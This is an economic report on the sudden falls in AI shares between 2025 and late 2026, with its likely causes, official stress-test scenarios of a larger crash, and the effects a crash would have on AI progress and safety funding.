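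William Gildea tried to reduce the bias that comes from studying famous bubbles by starting with nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had booms that required large physical construction, and three-quarters of those booms ended in a bust. Share prices in these busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. Busts were more common than in the work of Greenwood and colleagues, who found roughly even odds of a bust after an industry's share prices had doubled. The difference may be because construction leaves companies with debt and hard-to-sell assets.

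Gildea's method can't remove the bias completely, because someone still has to decide which price rises count as booms, and crashes make booms easier to recognise. The 1830s railway boom shows that investors who hold on for longer can still profit after a bust within three years.

The opposite bias affects the claim that bubbles are useful. Railways and fibre are famous partly because people still use them, while few people remember abandoned networks. To estimate how often a bubble leaves something valuable behind, researchers would also have to count the technologies that raised a lot of money and then disappeared.

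## Sudden falls in AI shares, January 2025 to December 2026

AI shares fell sharply several times between January 2025 and December 2026. Up to October 2026, the largest AI builders kept or raised their spending plans after each fall. The falls had different causes, and some had little to do with what AI can do. Which shares and bonds moved is usually a better guide to a fall's cause than that day's headlines.

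### Four reasons for AI shares to fall

| What investors come to believe | Should fall most | Should rise or hold up | Government bond yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is less capable than they thought | Chipmakers, labs, data-centre owners | Companies that AI threatened to replace | Probably fall |
| AI is cheaper to build | Chipmakers, power suppliers, owners of expensive models | Companies that use AI | Probably fall, as AI companies borrow less |
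| The profits will go to others | The companies that lose business | Their rivals or customers | Little change |
| Money is dearer | Companies that must borrow, and any share whose profits lie far ahead | Companies with cash and steady profits | Rise, unless only risky borrowers pay more |

A company that uses AI to cut its costs should gain if AI gets cheaper but lose if AI turns out to be less capable. A chipmaker could lose in both cases, so we can't tell from its share price alone which has happened.

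Borrowing can become more expensive in two ways. If government bond yields rise, shares in homebuilders and food companies should fall along with AI shares. If lenders instead demand a larger credit spread, which is the extra yield on a risky borrower's debt, this mainly hurts companies that need to borrow. Doubts about AI can also widen credit spreads, so a wider spread isn't always a separate cause of a fall in AI shares.

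### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for R1's base model used about $5.6 million of computing time. The figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases, but it was far below what most investors thought such a model cost.

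A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia fell 17% and lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The chipmaker Broadcom also fell 17%, the power company Vistra fell 28%, and the Nasdaq fell 3%. Apple, Meta and the software company Salesforce rose. The ten-year government bond yield fell about a tenth of a percentage point.

This is roughly what we should expect if AI had become cheaper to build. It doesn't fit a loss of faith in AI's abilities, which would have given investors little reason to bid up Meta's shares. However, the timing is hard to reconcile with the efficient-market hypothesis, because R1 had been public for a week and the cost figure for a month. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart just before the crash, so investors may have reacted to the publicity as much as to the information.

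Nvidia rose 9% the next day but did not regain its earlier price until June, partly because American tariffs caused a separate crash in April. AI companies did not cut their spending. Within two weeks, Alphabet announced capital expenditure of about $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above their 2024 levels.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use far more of it. If the cost of a task falls by 90%, total spending still rises if customers run more than ten times as many tasks. Chip sales have grown since then, which suggests that Nadella was right.

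### The fall in software shares

In early 2026 investors sold software shares because they feared that AI would become good enough to replace the companies' products. A leading index of North American software shares lost about 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. At the end of that month Anthropic added plug-ins for legal, sales and financial tasks to Cowork, its AI agent for office work. On 3 February shares in the legal-information company Thomson Reuters fell about 16%, and those in LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, fell about 20%.

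In this case investors seem to have expected profits to move from one group of companies to another. Share prices reflected the expected losses, but they missed much of the possible gain because the most likely winner, Anthropic, was still private. Someone who judged investors' expectations of AI only from the overall market would have seen a modest fall and might have concluded that optimism was fading.

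The builders had no reason to hold back. At around the same time Amazon and Alphabet announced much higher capital expenditure for 2026.

### June and October 2026

The June slump had no obvious trigger. Amazon and Alphabet fell about 5% on Monday 22 June, and Nvidia, Micron and Broadcom led the market lower the next day. BNN Bloomberg's *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits* (2026) reports that investors were asking whether AI could earn enough to justify the spending. Investors had also recently learned how much outside money that spending required. Alphabet had said earlier in June that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares, and Amazon had sold $54 billion of bonds in March.

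Investors who doubted returns could have been expecting less capable AI, stronger competition or more expensive funding, and two days of falling prices aren't enough to tell which. AI shares fell again in July, when Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell, but the Nasdaq set a record on 6 October. When the June slump began, the four largest builders planned to spend up to $720 billion, and by late July they planned to spend up to $745 billion.

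Chip shares fell sharply again in mid-October, although chipmakers were reporting record profits and their customers were still investing heavily (CNA, *Why are AI stocks tumbling when demand is still booming?*, 2026). The bond market gave a clearer signal, as the yield on CoreWeave's long-term debt rose above 16% (Baker, *Is CoreWeave’s Very Bad Week the Beginning of the End*, 2026). CoreWeave doesn't pay that rate on its existing loans, but the yield indicates what new ones would cost. In the earlier example of a data centre with $8 billion of debt, a 10% interest rate was enough to eliminate the profit. Investors were also buying insurance against a default by Oracle (DiMauro, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, 2026).

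Borrowing costs fell for the US government while they rose for weak AI borrowers. The 30-year Treasury yield peaked on 5 October, the day before the Nasdaq's record, and was almost 0.4 percentage points lower by 4 November. The rise in interest rates over the summer may still have started the trouble, because companies pay higher rates only when they next borrow. But by October lenders seem to have been worried mainly about the borrowers themselves.

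### After the midterm elections

By election day, 3 November, the Nasdaq was about 8% below its record. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates for governor who favoured pausing data-centre construction won in several states, including Texas.

Most shares rose the next day. Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief* reports that the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies gained 3%, its best performance after a midterm election since 1982. Microsoft gained 6.7% and Amazon 6.1%, but Nvidia lost 3.2% and CoreWeave 9.9%.

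On Thursday 5 November the selling spread to almost everything. According to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and an index of chipmakers fell 12%. Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD fell 17%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028.

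The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record of about 12.7% a year, or $1.27 million a year to insure $10 million. If lenders recovered 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply a 19% chance of default each year, or about 65% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance want to be paid for taking the risk.

Limits on construction don't fit the table well, because they make AI harder to build rather than cheaper or less capable. They should help companies that already own data centres, which can charge higher rents when capacity is scarce. CoreWeave's shares fell anyway, presumably because their price depended on rapid expansion and the company needed its lenders to be patient about its debts.

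The hyperscalers did much better. *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (Baker, 2026) attributes this to the possibility that new restrictions would save them from borrowing for unprofitable projects. This fits the view that AI investment is a wasteful contest, because a legal limit would also apply to a company's rivals.

### The week to 20 November

The Nasdaq recovered a little, to about 25,100 points by 13 November. Over the next week it fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. Nvidia's shares kept falling even after it reported on 17 November that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled to $115.8 billion.

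Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday. Investors in the offering had paid $83 a share, and the price briefly reached $115.10, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reports that the price fell 9.1% on Friday to $88.30, which was 23% below the peak but 6% above the offer price. Chip shares lost 10.7% on the same day, and the main Japanese and South Korean indexes each lost more than 5%.

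The hyperscalers' shares show most clearly how the two November falls differed. The figures come from Baker and Croucher.

| Company | Week to 6 November | Week to 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | +2.1% | −10.3% |
| Amazon | +7.9% | −7.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.7% | −7.5% |
| Meta | −0.8% | −12.6% |
| Nvidia | −8.8% | −23% |

In the second week investors sold builders, suppliers and Anthropic together, which looks more like a general loss of confidence in AI profits, or in the funding behind them, than fear of construction limits. If that fear had caused both falls, the hyperscalers' shares should have held up both times.

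### Weighing the suggested causes

High bond yields are a popular explanation for the fall in AI shares. The ten-year yield rose from 4.84% on 5 November to about 5.05% on 19 November. If a share's dividends grow steadily, a similar rise in the discount rate, from 7% to 7.2%, lowers its price by about 5% when dividend growth is 3%, and by 9% when it is 5%. Higher yields could therefore explain a meaningful part of the fall.

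High yields made AI shares more vulnerable but probably didn't set off the fall. The ten-year yield dropped to 4.93% on Friday 20 November, the worst day of the fall, although a lower yield should have helped AI shares. Most shares outside technology rose, including the homebuilder Lennar, whose customers depend on mortgages. On 1 December, chip shares rose strongly even as the yield climbed back to 5.05%, according to *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 강세에 3일째 상승⋯나스닥 1.31% ↑* (정, 2026).

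Anthropic's listing could have hurt other AI shares if investors sold them to make room for it. It also gave investors a public price for a leading lab, which made it harder to hold vague hopes about such a lab's value. However, the S&P 500's run of seven daily falls to 20 November began a week before Anthropic's shares started trading. Anthropic also fell slightly less than chip shares on Friday. It looks more like Anthropic was caught in the sell-off than that it caused it, though investors could have begun selling in anticipation of the listing.

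Opposition to data centres explains the first November fall much better than the second. Investors had known the election results for almost two weeks by 16 November, and the Nasdaq had partly recovered. The opposition may still have made investors quicker to sell when other bad news came.

Nvidia's crisis was more recent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month amid a personal scandal. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) links the 14% drop in Nvidia's shares on 20 November to reports that American regulators were examining its accounting. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion from its peak value of about $5.7 trillion. Its 23% fall in the final week works out to roughly $1 trillion of that loss, or a quarter of the Nasdaq's total loss.

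Croucher argues that one company's troubles can't explain such a wide fall. AMD's 13% loss on 20 November supports this, since a rival should gain from a scandal at Nvidia. But Nvidia helps to finance its customers, as Baker (2026) points out in *The AI Bubble*, so doubts about its accounts are also doubts about their funding. Baker adds that Huang's successor might have been unwilling or unable to continue the financing deals.

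Nvidia's shares rose sharply after its board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. By 1 December the Nasdaq had regained more than four-fifths of what it had lost in the week to 20 November. The recovery suggests that Nvidia's crisis contributed substantially to the Nasdaq's fall, although a report that the US government might buy a stake in the company also lifted Nvidia's share price.

The crisis at Nvidia is therefore the most likely trigger. It did so much damage because AI shares were expensive, yields were high and lenders were already nervous. None of the suggested causes involved AI proving less capable than investors had thought, so the loss of $4 trillion is very weak evidence that investors changed their minds about AGI.

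### The trouble with same-day explanations

Journalists have to explain a fall in AI shares within hours, and they can nearly always find bad news to blame. Suppose five important stories appear each day, each equally likely to be good or bad for AI shares. At least one will be bad on 97% of days. Journalists then cite a bad story to explain a fall or a good one to explain a rise.

On 4 November 2026, reports attributed the Dow's best day after a midterm in 44 years to the election results. The next day, they attributed a 3.4% fall to the same results. Investors may have needed a day to work out what the results meant for data centres, although CoreWeave's 9.9% fall on 4 November suggests that some had already done so.

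trend.at's *US-Börsen* (2026) says that a report on OpenAI's ambitious revenue and investment plans supported AI shares on 1 December. AI shares fell on 4 December after a report that OpenAI's revenue was behind its targets.

An explanation is more credible if it correctly predicts which shares should rise as well as which should fall. The DeepSeek explanation does this, and so does the data-centre explanation for the week of the elections, because the companies that rent out computing power fell and most hyperscalers didn't. "Worries about a bubble" fits any fall in AI shares, so it explains very little.

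### Prices, credit and spending by early December

Nvidia fell another 7.8% on Friday 4 December, the last trading day before this report's cut-off. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the drop to news that the company would probably delay its quarterly filing. The Nasdaq fell 2.4% to close at 24,187, which was 7% above its low of 20 November but about 12% below its October record.

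OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). That implies a target of about $62 billion. Some data-centre loans depend on OpenAI's growth, though missing an ambitious target doesn't mean demand is weak.

Weak borrowers had not shared fully in the recovery. In early November, Oracle's longest-dated bonds yielded over 8.7%, more than three percentage points above 30-year government bonds and a level typical of high-risk companies. Its shares fell on 4 December to their lowest level in more than three years.

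The four largest builders still planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 when they last reported, in late October, before either November fall. Some signs of caution followed. Baker reports that Microsoft cancelled an agreement to rent computing power from Oracle, two weeks after pulling out of a large British data-centre project. Microsoft blamed the British decision on power supply and had already complained that suppliers were delivering capacity late, so it may doubt its suppliers more than it doubts demand. Nvidia said it would be "disciplined and selective" about supporting its customers' projects.

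These changes are small compared with $720 billion, but they affect the companies that depend most on outside money, where the loop between share prices and investment should be strongest.

### A deflating bubble or a panic?

Dean Baker, an economist who had long argued that AI was a bubble, saw November as the start of its collapse. He thought the bubble was sending money to the wrong places and would do less damage if it burst sooner. The order in which companies fell supports his reading, since those with heavy debts and no large profits from other work fell earliest and furthest, as telecom newcomers did after 2000. Oracle's shares did not recover in the rebound.

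Dan Ives, a technology analyst, called the fall a "panic driven sell-off" caused by a "perfect storm" of the elections, Huang's departure and fear of the Federal Reserve. He advised investors not to sell. Nvidia's revenue had doubled, and hyperscalers' earnings had roughly kept up with expectations. The quick rebound after Huang's return is also consistent with a panic.

Other signs of panic were fairly mild. The VIX index, which measures how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move, closed at 28.18 on 5 November, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026). That level implies a typical daily move of about 1.8%. In the panic of March 2020, the index passed 80.

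Nvidia's high revenue, the defenders' best evidence, is also less useful than it looks because it comes partly from the building boom. Baker's critics could fairly reply that a bad week is weak evidence for a crash Baker has predicted for more than a year, since one was bound to happen eventually.

Falling prices and rising profits also fit Pástor and Veronesi's theory that shares fall because investors come to see AI as a risk to the whole economy. But if that were the main reason, shares outside technology should have fallen too, and most of them rose on 20 November.

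The data so far support a middle position. Lenders and investors became much less willing to fund weak AI companies in October, before the elections and Huang's resignation, and that change has lasted. The extra fall in late November had mostly reversed by 1 December, so it looks more like fright than a considered judgement about AI.

The next spending plans, due with company results in early 2027, should help settle the remaining questions. If hyperscalers cut their plans while customers are still queuing for computing power, the problem is funding or politics, but if rents for AI chips are falling at the time, demand has disappointed and the critics are largely right. Baker suggests watching the official US producer price index for computer equipment, which had been rising at a double-digit annual rate for about eighteen months. A sudden slowdown would be an early sign that buyers were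 losing interest, though it could also mean that chipmakers had caught up with their orders.

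## Models and stress tests of a larger repricing

The falls of 2025 and 2026 were too brief to do much damage outside the stock market. Several official institutions have modelled a larger, lasting fall. Their results look more like a recession than a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis, but the models mostly assume, rather than predict, how badly lenders would panic. The models provide much less information about the opposite shock, in which investors suddenly come to expect AGI soon.

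### The IMF's scenarios

In a mild scenario published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October 2025, a moderate fall in AI shares combined with tighter credit lowers world growth by 0.4%, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026).

The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* contains a harsher four-part scenario, in which AI's productivity gains disappoint and investors become less willing to take risks.

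| Part of the scenario | Main assumptions | Effect on world output |
|---|---|---|
| AI construction | Total US investment falls 3% | −0.2% to −0.3% |
| Share prices and credit | US shares fall 20% and others 15%; companies pay 0.5–1 percentage points more to borrow | −0.6% to −0.7% |
| Government bonds | Investors demand 0.3–0.5 points more on long-term bonds in rich countries, and 0.75–1 point more elsewhere | −0.3% |
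| The dollar | Investors want fewer American assets, and the dollar falls 6% | About zero |

World output is 1.2% lower in the first year than in the IMF's main forecast. The loss is 1.5% in the United States, 1% in the euro area and 0.3% in China. An American economy that would otherwise have grown by 2% would grow by 0.5%, and the IMF counts growth below 1% as a mild recession.

Most of the global loss comes from shareholders losing wealth and lenders becoming more cautious, while cancelled construction causes only about a fifth. Cancelled construction lowers US output by 0.3% in the first year and 0.6% in the second. The US effect is limited because much of the equipment comes from Asia, which shares the damage.

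The scenario is not especially severe, since a 20% fall in American shares is about half the size of the dot-com crash. The higher borrowing costs are also an assumption, so the model can't show whether defaults at AI companies would push those costs up further. In the model, central banks can cut interest rates, whereas in November 2026 the Federal Reserve was still raising them.

The IMF thinks American shares are only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom, but the market is much bigger relative to the economy. American shares were worth 226% of GDP in January 2026, compared with 132% in 2001. A 20% fall now would destroy wealth equal to 45% of GDP. In 2001 it would have taken a 34% fall to do that.

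### How much less shareholders would spend

In an essay for *The Economist* (2025), Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the IMF, estimated that a full repeat of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of American GDP in 2024. Foreign investors would lose another $15 trillion, according to the radio programme The Indicator from Planet Money (2025). American consumption growth would drop by 3.5 percentage points, and economic growth would fall to roughly zero.

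The size of the loss is plausible. Econbrowser's *What If?* puts American households' holdings of shares and mutual funds at about $51 trillion in mid-2025, and considers a 26% fall, which would cost them $13 trillion. Losing $20 trillion would take a 39% fall, close to the IMF's measure of the dot-com crash.

How much less would people spend? Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, considers a fall in the ratio of share prices to earnings from 40 to 30, and puts households' direct holdings of shares at about $40 trillion. If earnings don't change, households lose a quarter of that, or $10 trillion. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, compared American counties and estimated that people spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of share wealth. If the effect is the same in reverse,

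$40 trillion × 25% × 0.032 = $320 billion a year

This is about 1% of American GDP, the same as the fall in consumption in the IMF's scenario. A loss of $20 trillion would cut consumer spending by $640 billion, or about 3%, a little less than Gopinath's figure.

If the Nasdaq's $4 trillion loss in one week of November 2026 had lasted, it would have cut spending by at most $128 billion a year. People adjust their spending over a year or two, so a loss that reverses within two weeks has little effect on it.

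The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 62% of Americans said they owned shares. But the richest tenth of households own most of the market by value. They can absorb losses without missing a mortgage payment, which makes a wave of household defaults like that of 2008 less likely. They would still spend less, though, which would hurt the businesses they buy from and those businesses' staff, many of whom own few shares.

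The usual estimate of 3.2 cents may be too low for this boom. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* reports that AI-related assets produced nearly half the increase in Americans' wealth over the previous year, and that households had got used to saving less. If they tried to rebuild their savings quickly, spending would fall further than that estimate implies.

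### From defaults to forced selling

In May 2026 the ECB simulated a crisis in private credit. It assumed that 10% of ordinary private loans default and that lenders lose half of what they are owed on those, a total loss of €5 per €100 lent. For loans to software companies, it assumed that 30% default and lenders lose 80% on those, a total loss of €24 per €100 lent. It then added defaults on software companies' other risky debt, and finally a market panic in which share prices fall 30% and high-yield bonds lose a quarter of their value.

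Euro-area banks lose at most 1.3% of their equity, even after the panic. Their private-credit exposure is only €62.5 billion, and other lenders usually take the first losses. Insurers have €211 billion, or 2.3% of their assets, in private credit, and pension funds have €52 billion, or 1.4%.

Insurers and pension funds would lose far more from the panic than from the defaults. If software companies had received a quarter of insurers' private loans, the defaults would cost insurers about €21 billion, or 0.2% of their assets. An insurer with a tenth of its assets in shares would lose 3% of its assets from the fall in share prices alone. The ECB thinks most of these institutions could wait for prices to recover, because their customers can't all demand their money at once.

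The simulation covers only part of an AI crash, because it mainly affects software companies rather than developers with half-finished data centres. The bank figures also cover only twelve banks and count only money already drawn, although companies tend to draw on every credit line they have in a crisis.

The ECB compares private credit with American subprime mortgages before 2008. Both markets were worth about $1.5 trillion, but subprime mortgages equalled 10.9% of American GDP, while private credit equalled 4.7% at the end of 2024. Private credit funds also borrow less, and most of their investors can't withdraw quickly. However, the ECB cites estimates that lending for AI data centres could add as much as $900 billion to this $1.4 trillion market over the next few years.

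The Bank of England's November 2026 assessment gives more weight to leveraged hedge funds. Many of them buy government bonds with money borrowed through repo, a type of short-term loan secured on the bonds. A fund with $20 of bonds for every $1 of its own money loses a fifth of its capital if bond prices fall by 1%, and has to sell about 19% of its bonds to get back to its original ratio.

Hedge funds could spread an AI crash to unrelated markets. A fund that loses money on AI shares may sell government bonds to meet its margin calls, just when other investors are counting on those bonds to hold their value. The Bank of England reports that hedge funds' selling contributed to a rise in French bond yields in 2026, although little of the trouble spread to other countries. It warns that in a severe crisis, such selling could also hurt the banks that lend to the funds.

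*Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that in the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test isn't specific to AI, and the IMF judges the world's banks resilient overall. But banks that are short of capital lend less, so even companies with no connection to AI could find it harder to borrow.

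Vamvakidis and Wu also count fourteen circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. The ECB's simulation doesn't include losses on such deals, and the IMF's April scenario doesn't appear to either, based on its published assumptions.

### If investors suddenly expected AGI

In the standard theory, news that AGI was close would push up long-term interest rates. The optimistic AI scenario in the IMF's April report is very mild. American investment rises by 2–4%, output by up to 0.5%, and the Federal Reserve's rate by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

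Chow and colleagues' calculations, described earlier, point to much larger moves. Consider a 30-year government bond that pays $5.50 a year and sells for $100, so that it yields 5.5%, about the American level in November 2026. If the yield rises to y, the price becomes

5.50 × [1 − (1 + y)⁻³⁰]/y + 100 × (1 + y)⁻³⁰

At a yield of 8.5%, the yearly payments are worth $59.10 and the final $100 is worth $8.70, for a total of about $68. The table also shows the monthly payment on a new 30-year mortgage of $400,000 if mortgage rates start at 7% and rise by the same amount.

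| Added chance of explosive growth or extinction within ten years | Rise in long-term rates | Price of the bond | Monthly mortgage payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $100 | $2,661 |
| About 10% | 1 point | $87 | $2,935 |
| About 26% | 3 points | $68 | $3,510 |
| 50% | 6.5 points | $48 | $4,582 |

A buyer who can afford $2,661 a month could borrow only about $303,000 if mortgage rates rose by three points. Most American homeowners have fixed rates and would pay no more, but many couldn't afford to move. Their lenders would then earn far less than the market rate on those loans.

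This kind of loss brought down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw. A bank with $100 of assets, $10 of capital and $20 in 30-year bonds would lose $6.40, or 64% of its capital, if yields rose by three percentage points.

Governments would pay the higher interest rates gradually, as they refinanced old debt. American government debt is about 120% of GDP. If rates rose by three percentage points and the government refinanced a fifth of its debt each year, the extra interest would be 0.7% of GDP in the first year and 3.6% in the fifth. Over five years this would add about 11% of GDP to the debt, not counting interest on the extra borrowing.

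Faster growth would eventually raise tax revenue, and if growth rose as much as interest rates, government debt would be no harder to sustain. But interest rates would rise as soon as investors expected faster growth, perhaps years before it arrived, and some countries might never get it. The IMF warns that even an ordinary continuation of the boom could raise interest rates and strain public budgets, especially in countries whose growth doesn't benefit from AI.

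Companies that AI threatened to replace would face both lower earnings and higher interest costs. Private loans usually have floating rates, so borrowers' interest costs rise soon after central banks raise rates. A software company with $1 billion of debt at 9% and earnings of $150 million before interest has $60 million left after paying interest. If AI competition cuts those earnings to $100 million and its interest rate rises to 12%, it loses $20 million a year. The ECB's simulation, which includes heavy software defaults, therefore partly tests what happens if AI succeeds.

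Bonds usually cushion investors when shares crash, but in this case they would cause the losses. If the higher discount rate also pushed down ordinary shares, a pension fund with half its money in each would lose money on both. Higher rates would also reduce the present value of the pensions it owes, which would offset some of the loss.

Interest rates could instead fall as AGI approaches, as they do in Maresca's model of unequal gains. Bondholders would then profit, and governments could borrow cheaply to support people who lost their jobs.

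### What would stop in a crash, and what would carry on

An AI crash would first stop companies that need new outside money every year, such as small developers and companies that rent out chips. A lab that earned $50 billion a year and spent $80 billion would have to cut its spending by more than a third if investors stopped funding it.

The cuts would probably fall on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Roughly $5 billion of that went on research and training, mostly experiments rather than the final training of released models. A lab short of cash can cancel experiments within days, but it can't stop serving paying customers without losing its remaining revenue.

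The four largest builders could keep building for some time. In the third quarter of 2026, their operating cash flow covered about 88% of their capital expenditure. If cash kept coming in at that rate, they could spend roughly $740 billion a year without borrowing, provided they paid no dividends and bought back no shares. But their operating cash flow would shrink in a recession, and shareholders might insist on getting some of it.

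The five largest hyperscalers would have to cut spending in 2027 to half its 2026 level of $755 billion for their stock of AI computing equipment to stop growing. This estimate uses Wachter and Wachter's assumption that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year. On that assumption, the companies will own about $1.4 trillion of it at the end of 2026. If they hold spending at the 2026 level, the stock will still grow by 28% in 2027. If they spend $1,090 billion, it will grow by about 51%.

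Existing chips would also keep running. If their owner went bankrupt, creditors would take the chips and rent them out at any price that covered electricity and other running costs. Cheap computing would help universities, start-ups and the surviving labs. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security might also replace some of the lost investment, and a Chinese state programme wouldn't depend on American shareholders' confidence.

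### A short delay or a long one?

The case for a short delay relies on better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is equivalent to multiplying computing power by 2.8 each year. Meanwhile, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power labs used in their largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year.

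If a crash froze training runs at their current size for three years while algorithms improved at the usual rate, progress would continue at about 41% of its old speed, assuming 4.5-fold growth in computing power before the crash. Those three years would bring a little over one year's worth of progress, a delay of about 1.8 years. The halving time used to estimate algorithmic progress is uncertain, and its range of five to fourteen months gives a delay of between 1.4 and 2.2 years.

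The case for a long delay is that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take computing power, and many ideas help only at large scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of spending on computing. In the model, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. A three-year freeze would then delay progress by the full three years.

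Under OpenAI's own forecast of slower growth in computing, the model projects that AI able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than if the trend simply continued. That projection does not include a crash. A crash could also depress investment for years, as the telecoms bust did, and new chip factories and power stations take a long time to build.

The long-delay model probably ties algorithmic progress too tightly to new computing power, since researchers can still learn a good deal from the chips they have. A financial crash that left demand intact would more plausibly delay AGI by one to three years than by a decade. The delay could be much longer if the crash came because AI had stopped improving or customers didn't want it, but then those problems would have caused both the crash and the delay.

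### Money and time for AI safety

Much of the money for independent AI safety research comes from a few donors with technology fortunes. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in Anthropic shares. A fall in those shares would shrink the labs' budgets and the money available for safety research at the same time.

Such a shortage has happened before. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $130 million to AI safety and other long-term causes by mid-2022, but it shut down when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Open Philanthropy, then the largest remaining funder in the field, paused most new commitments in these areas while it decided how to respond.

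New grants can fall much faster than a donor's wealth. A donor with $10 billion of AI shares who gives away 5% a year has $500 million to spend. If the donor has already promised $200 million of that, $300 million is left for new projects. If the shares halve in value, the budget falls to $250 million and only $50 million is left. Donors can avoid this by selling some of their shares while prices are high.

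Labs would also be under pressure to cut staff who don't bring in revenue. In early 2023, while it was investing billions in OpenAI, Microsoft disbanded a team that worked on the ethics of its AI products, as part of 10,000 job cuts. It kept a central office for responsible AI. Some safety work would be harder to cut, because customers won't pay for AI agents that leak their data or delete their files.

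On the other hand, a slowdown gives researchers and governments more time. If a crash delayed AGI from five years away to seven, and safety research ran at half speed for two years before recovering, researchers would still complete the equivalent of six years' work instead of five. Part of that gain could disappear if labs came out of the slump with cheap chips and better algorithms and made several years' progress at once. Some safety research would also be delayed, because it needs the newest models and those would arrive later.

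### Proposed policies

The ECB wants better data on private credit, starting with a definition that all countries share. It can't be sure who holds the loans, which adds to the risk of the indiscriminate selling that Barr fears. Lenders object that reporting is expensive and could reveal confidential information about their clients. Disclosure also wouldn't reduce the debt, and investors who saw all of it might panic sooner.

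Vamvakidis and Wu go further and propose limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, such as making banks hold more capital against loans to these sectors or capping how much any bank can lend to them. The cost needn't be high. If a bank has to replace $4 of deposits that cost 5% with $4 of its own capital that costs 10%, a $100 loan costs it 20 cents more a year.

The harder objection is that limits on banks alone could push AI lending towards lenders that regulators monitor less closely. Stricter rules for banks after 2008 helped private credit to grow. If regulators tighten the rules after a crash has begun, they also make it harder for sound companies to refinance.

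The IMF advises cutting interest rates quickly in a crash. But Vamvakidis and Wu, like economists at the ECB, see much less room for such help than in the past, because public debt, inflation and borrowing costs are high.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a set of proposals published by Vanderbilt University, sets out more ambitious plans for the United States. Congress would turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and pay for AI research that companies dropped. It would also expand unemployment insurance, hire people through a digital version of the 1930s public-works programme, and regulate large digital companies like utilities. The plans include a "Glass-Steagall for AI", drawing on the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from trading in securities.

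A public cloud could be a bargain if the government bought data centres at bankruptcy prices, as later owners of unused fibre did. But the chips would soon need replacing, and electricity would cost a lot in the meantime. If the government paid too much, it would be rescuing the lenders. People who welcome a slowdown for safety reasons might also object to using public money to restart the research, unless the money went mainly to work that companies neglect.

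Protecting against a jump in interest rates requires different policies. A government that borrows for 30 years fixes its interest costs for that period, but it overpays if rates later fall. In the euro area, however, the ECB reports that weaker demand from pension funds has made short-term debt more attractive to issue, so governments have to refinance more often and a rise in rates would increase their costs sooner.
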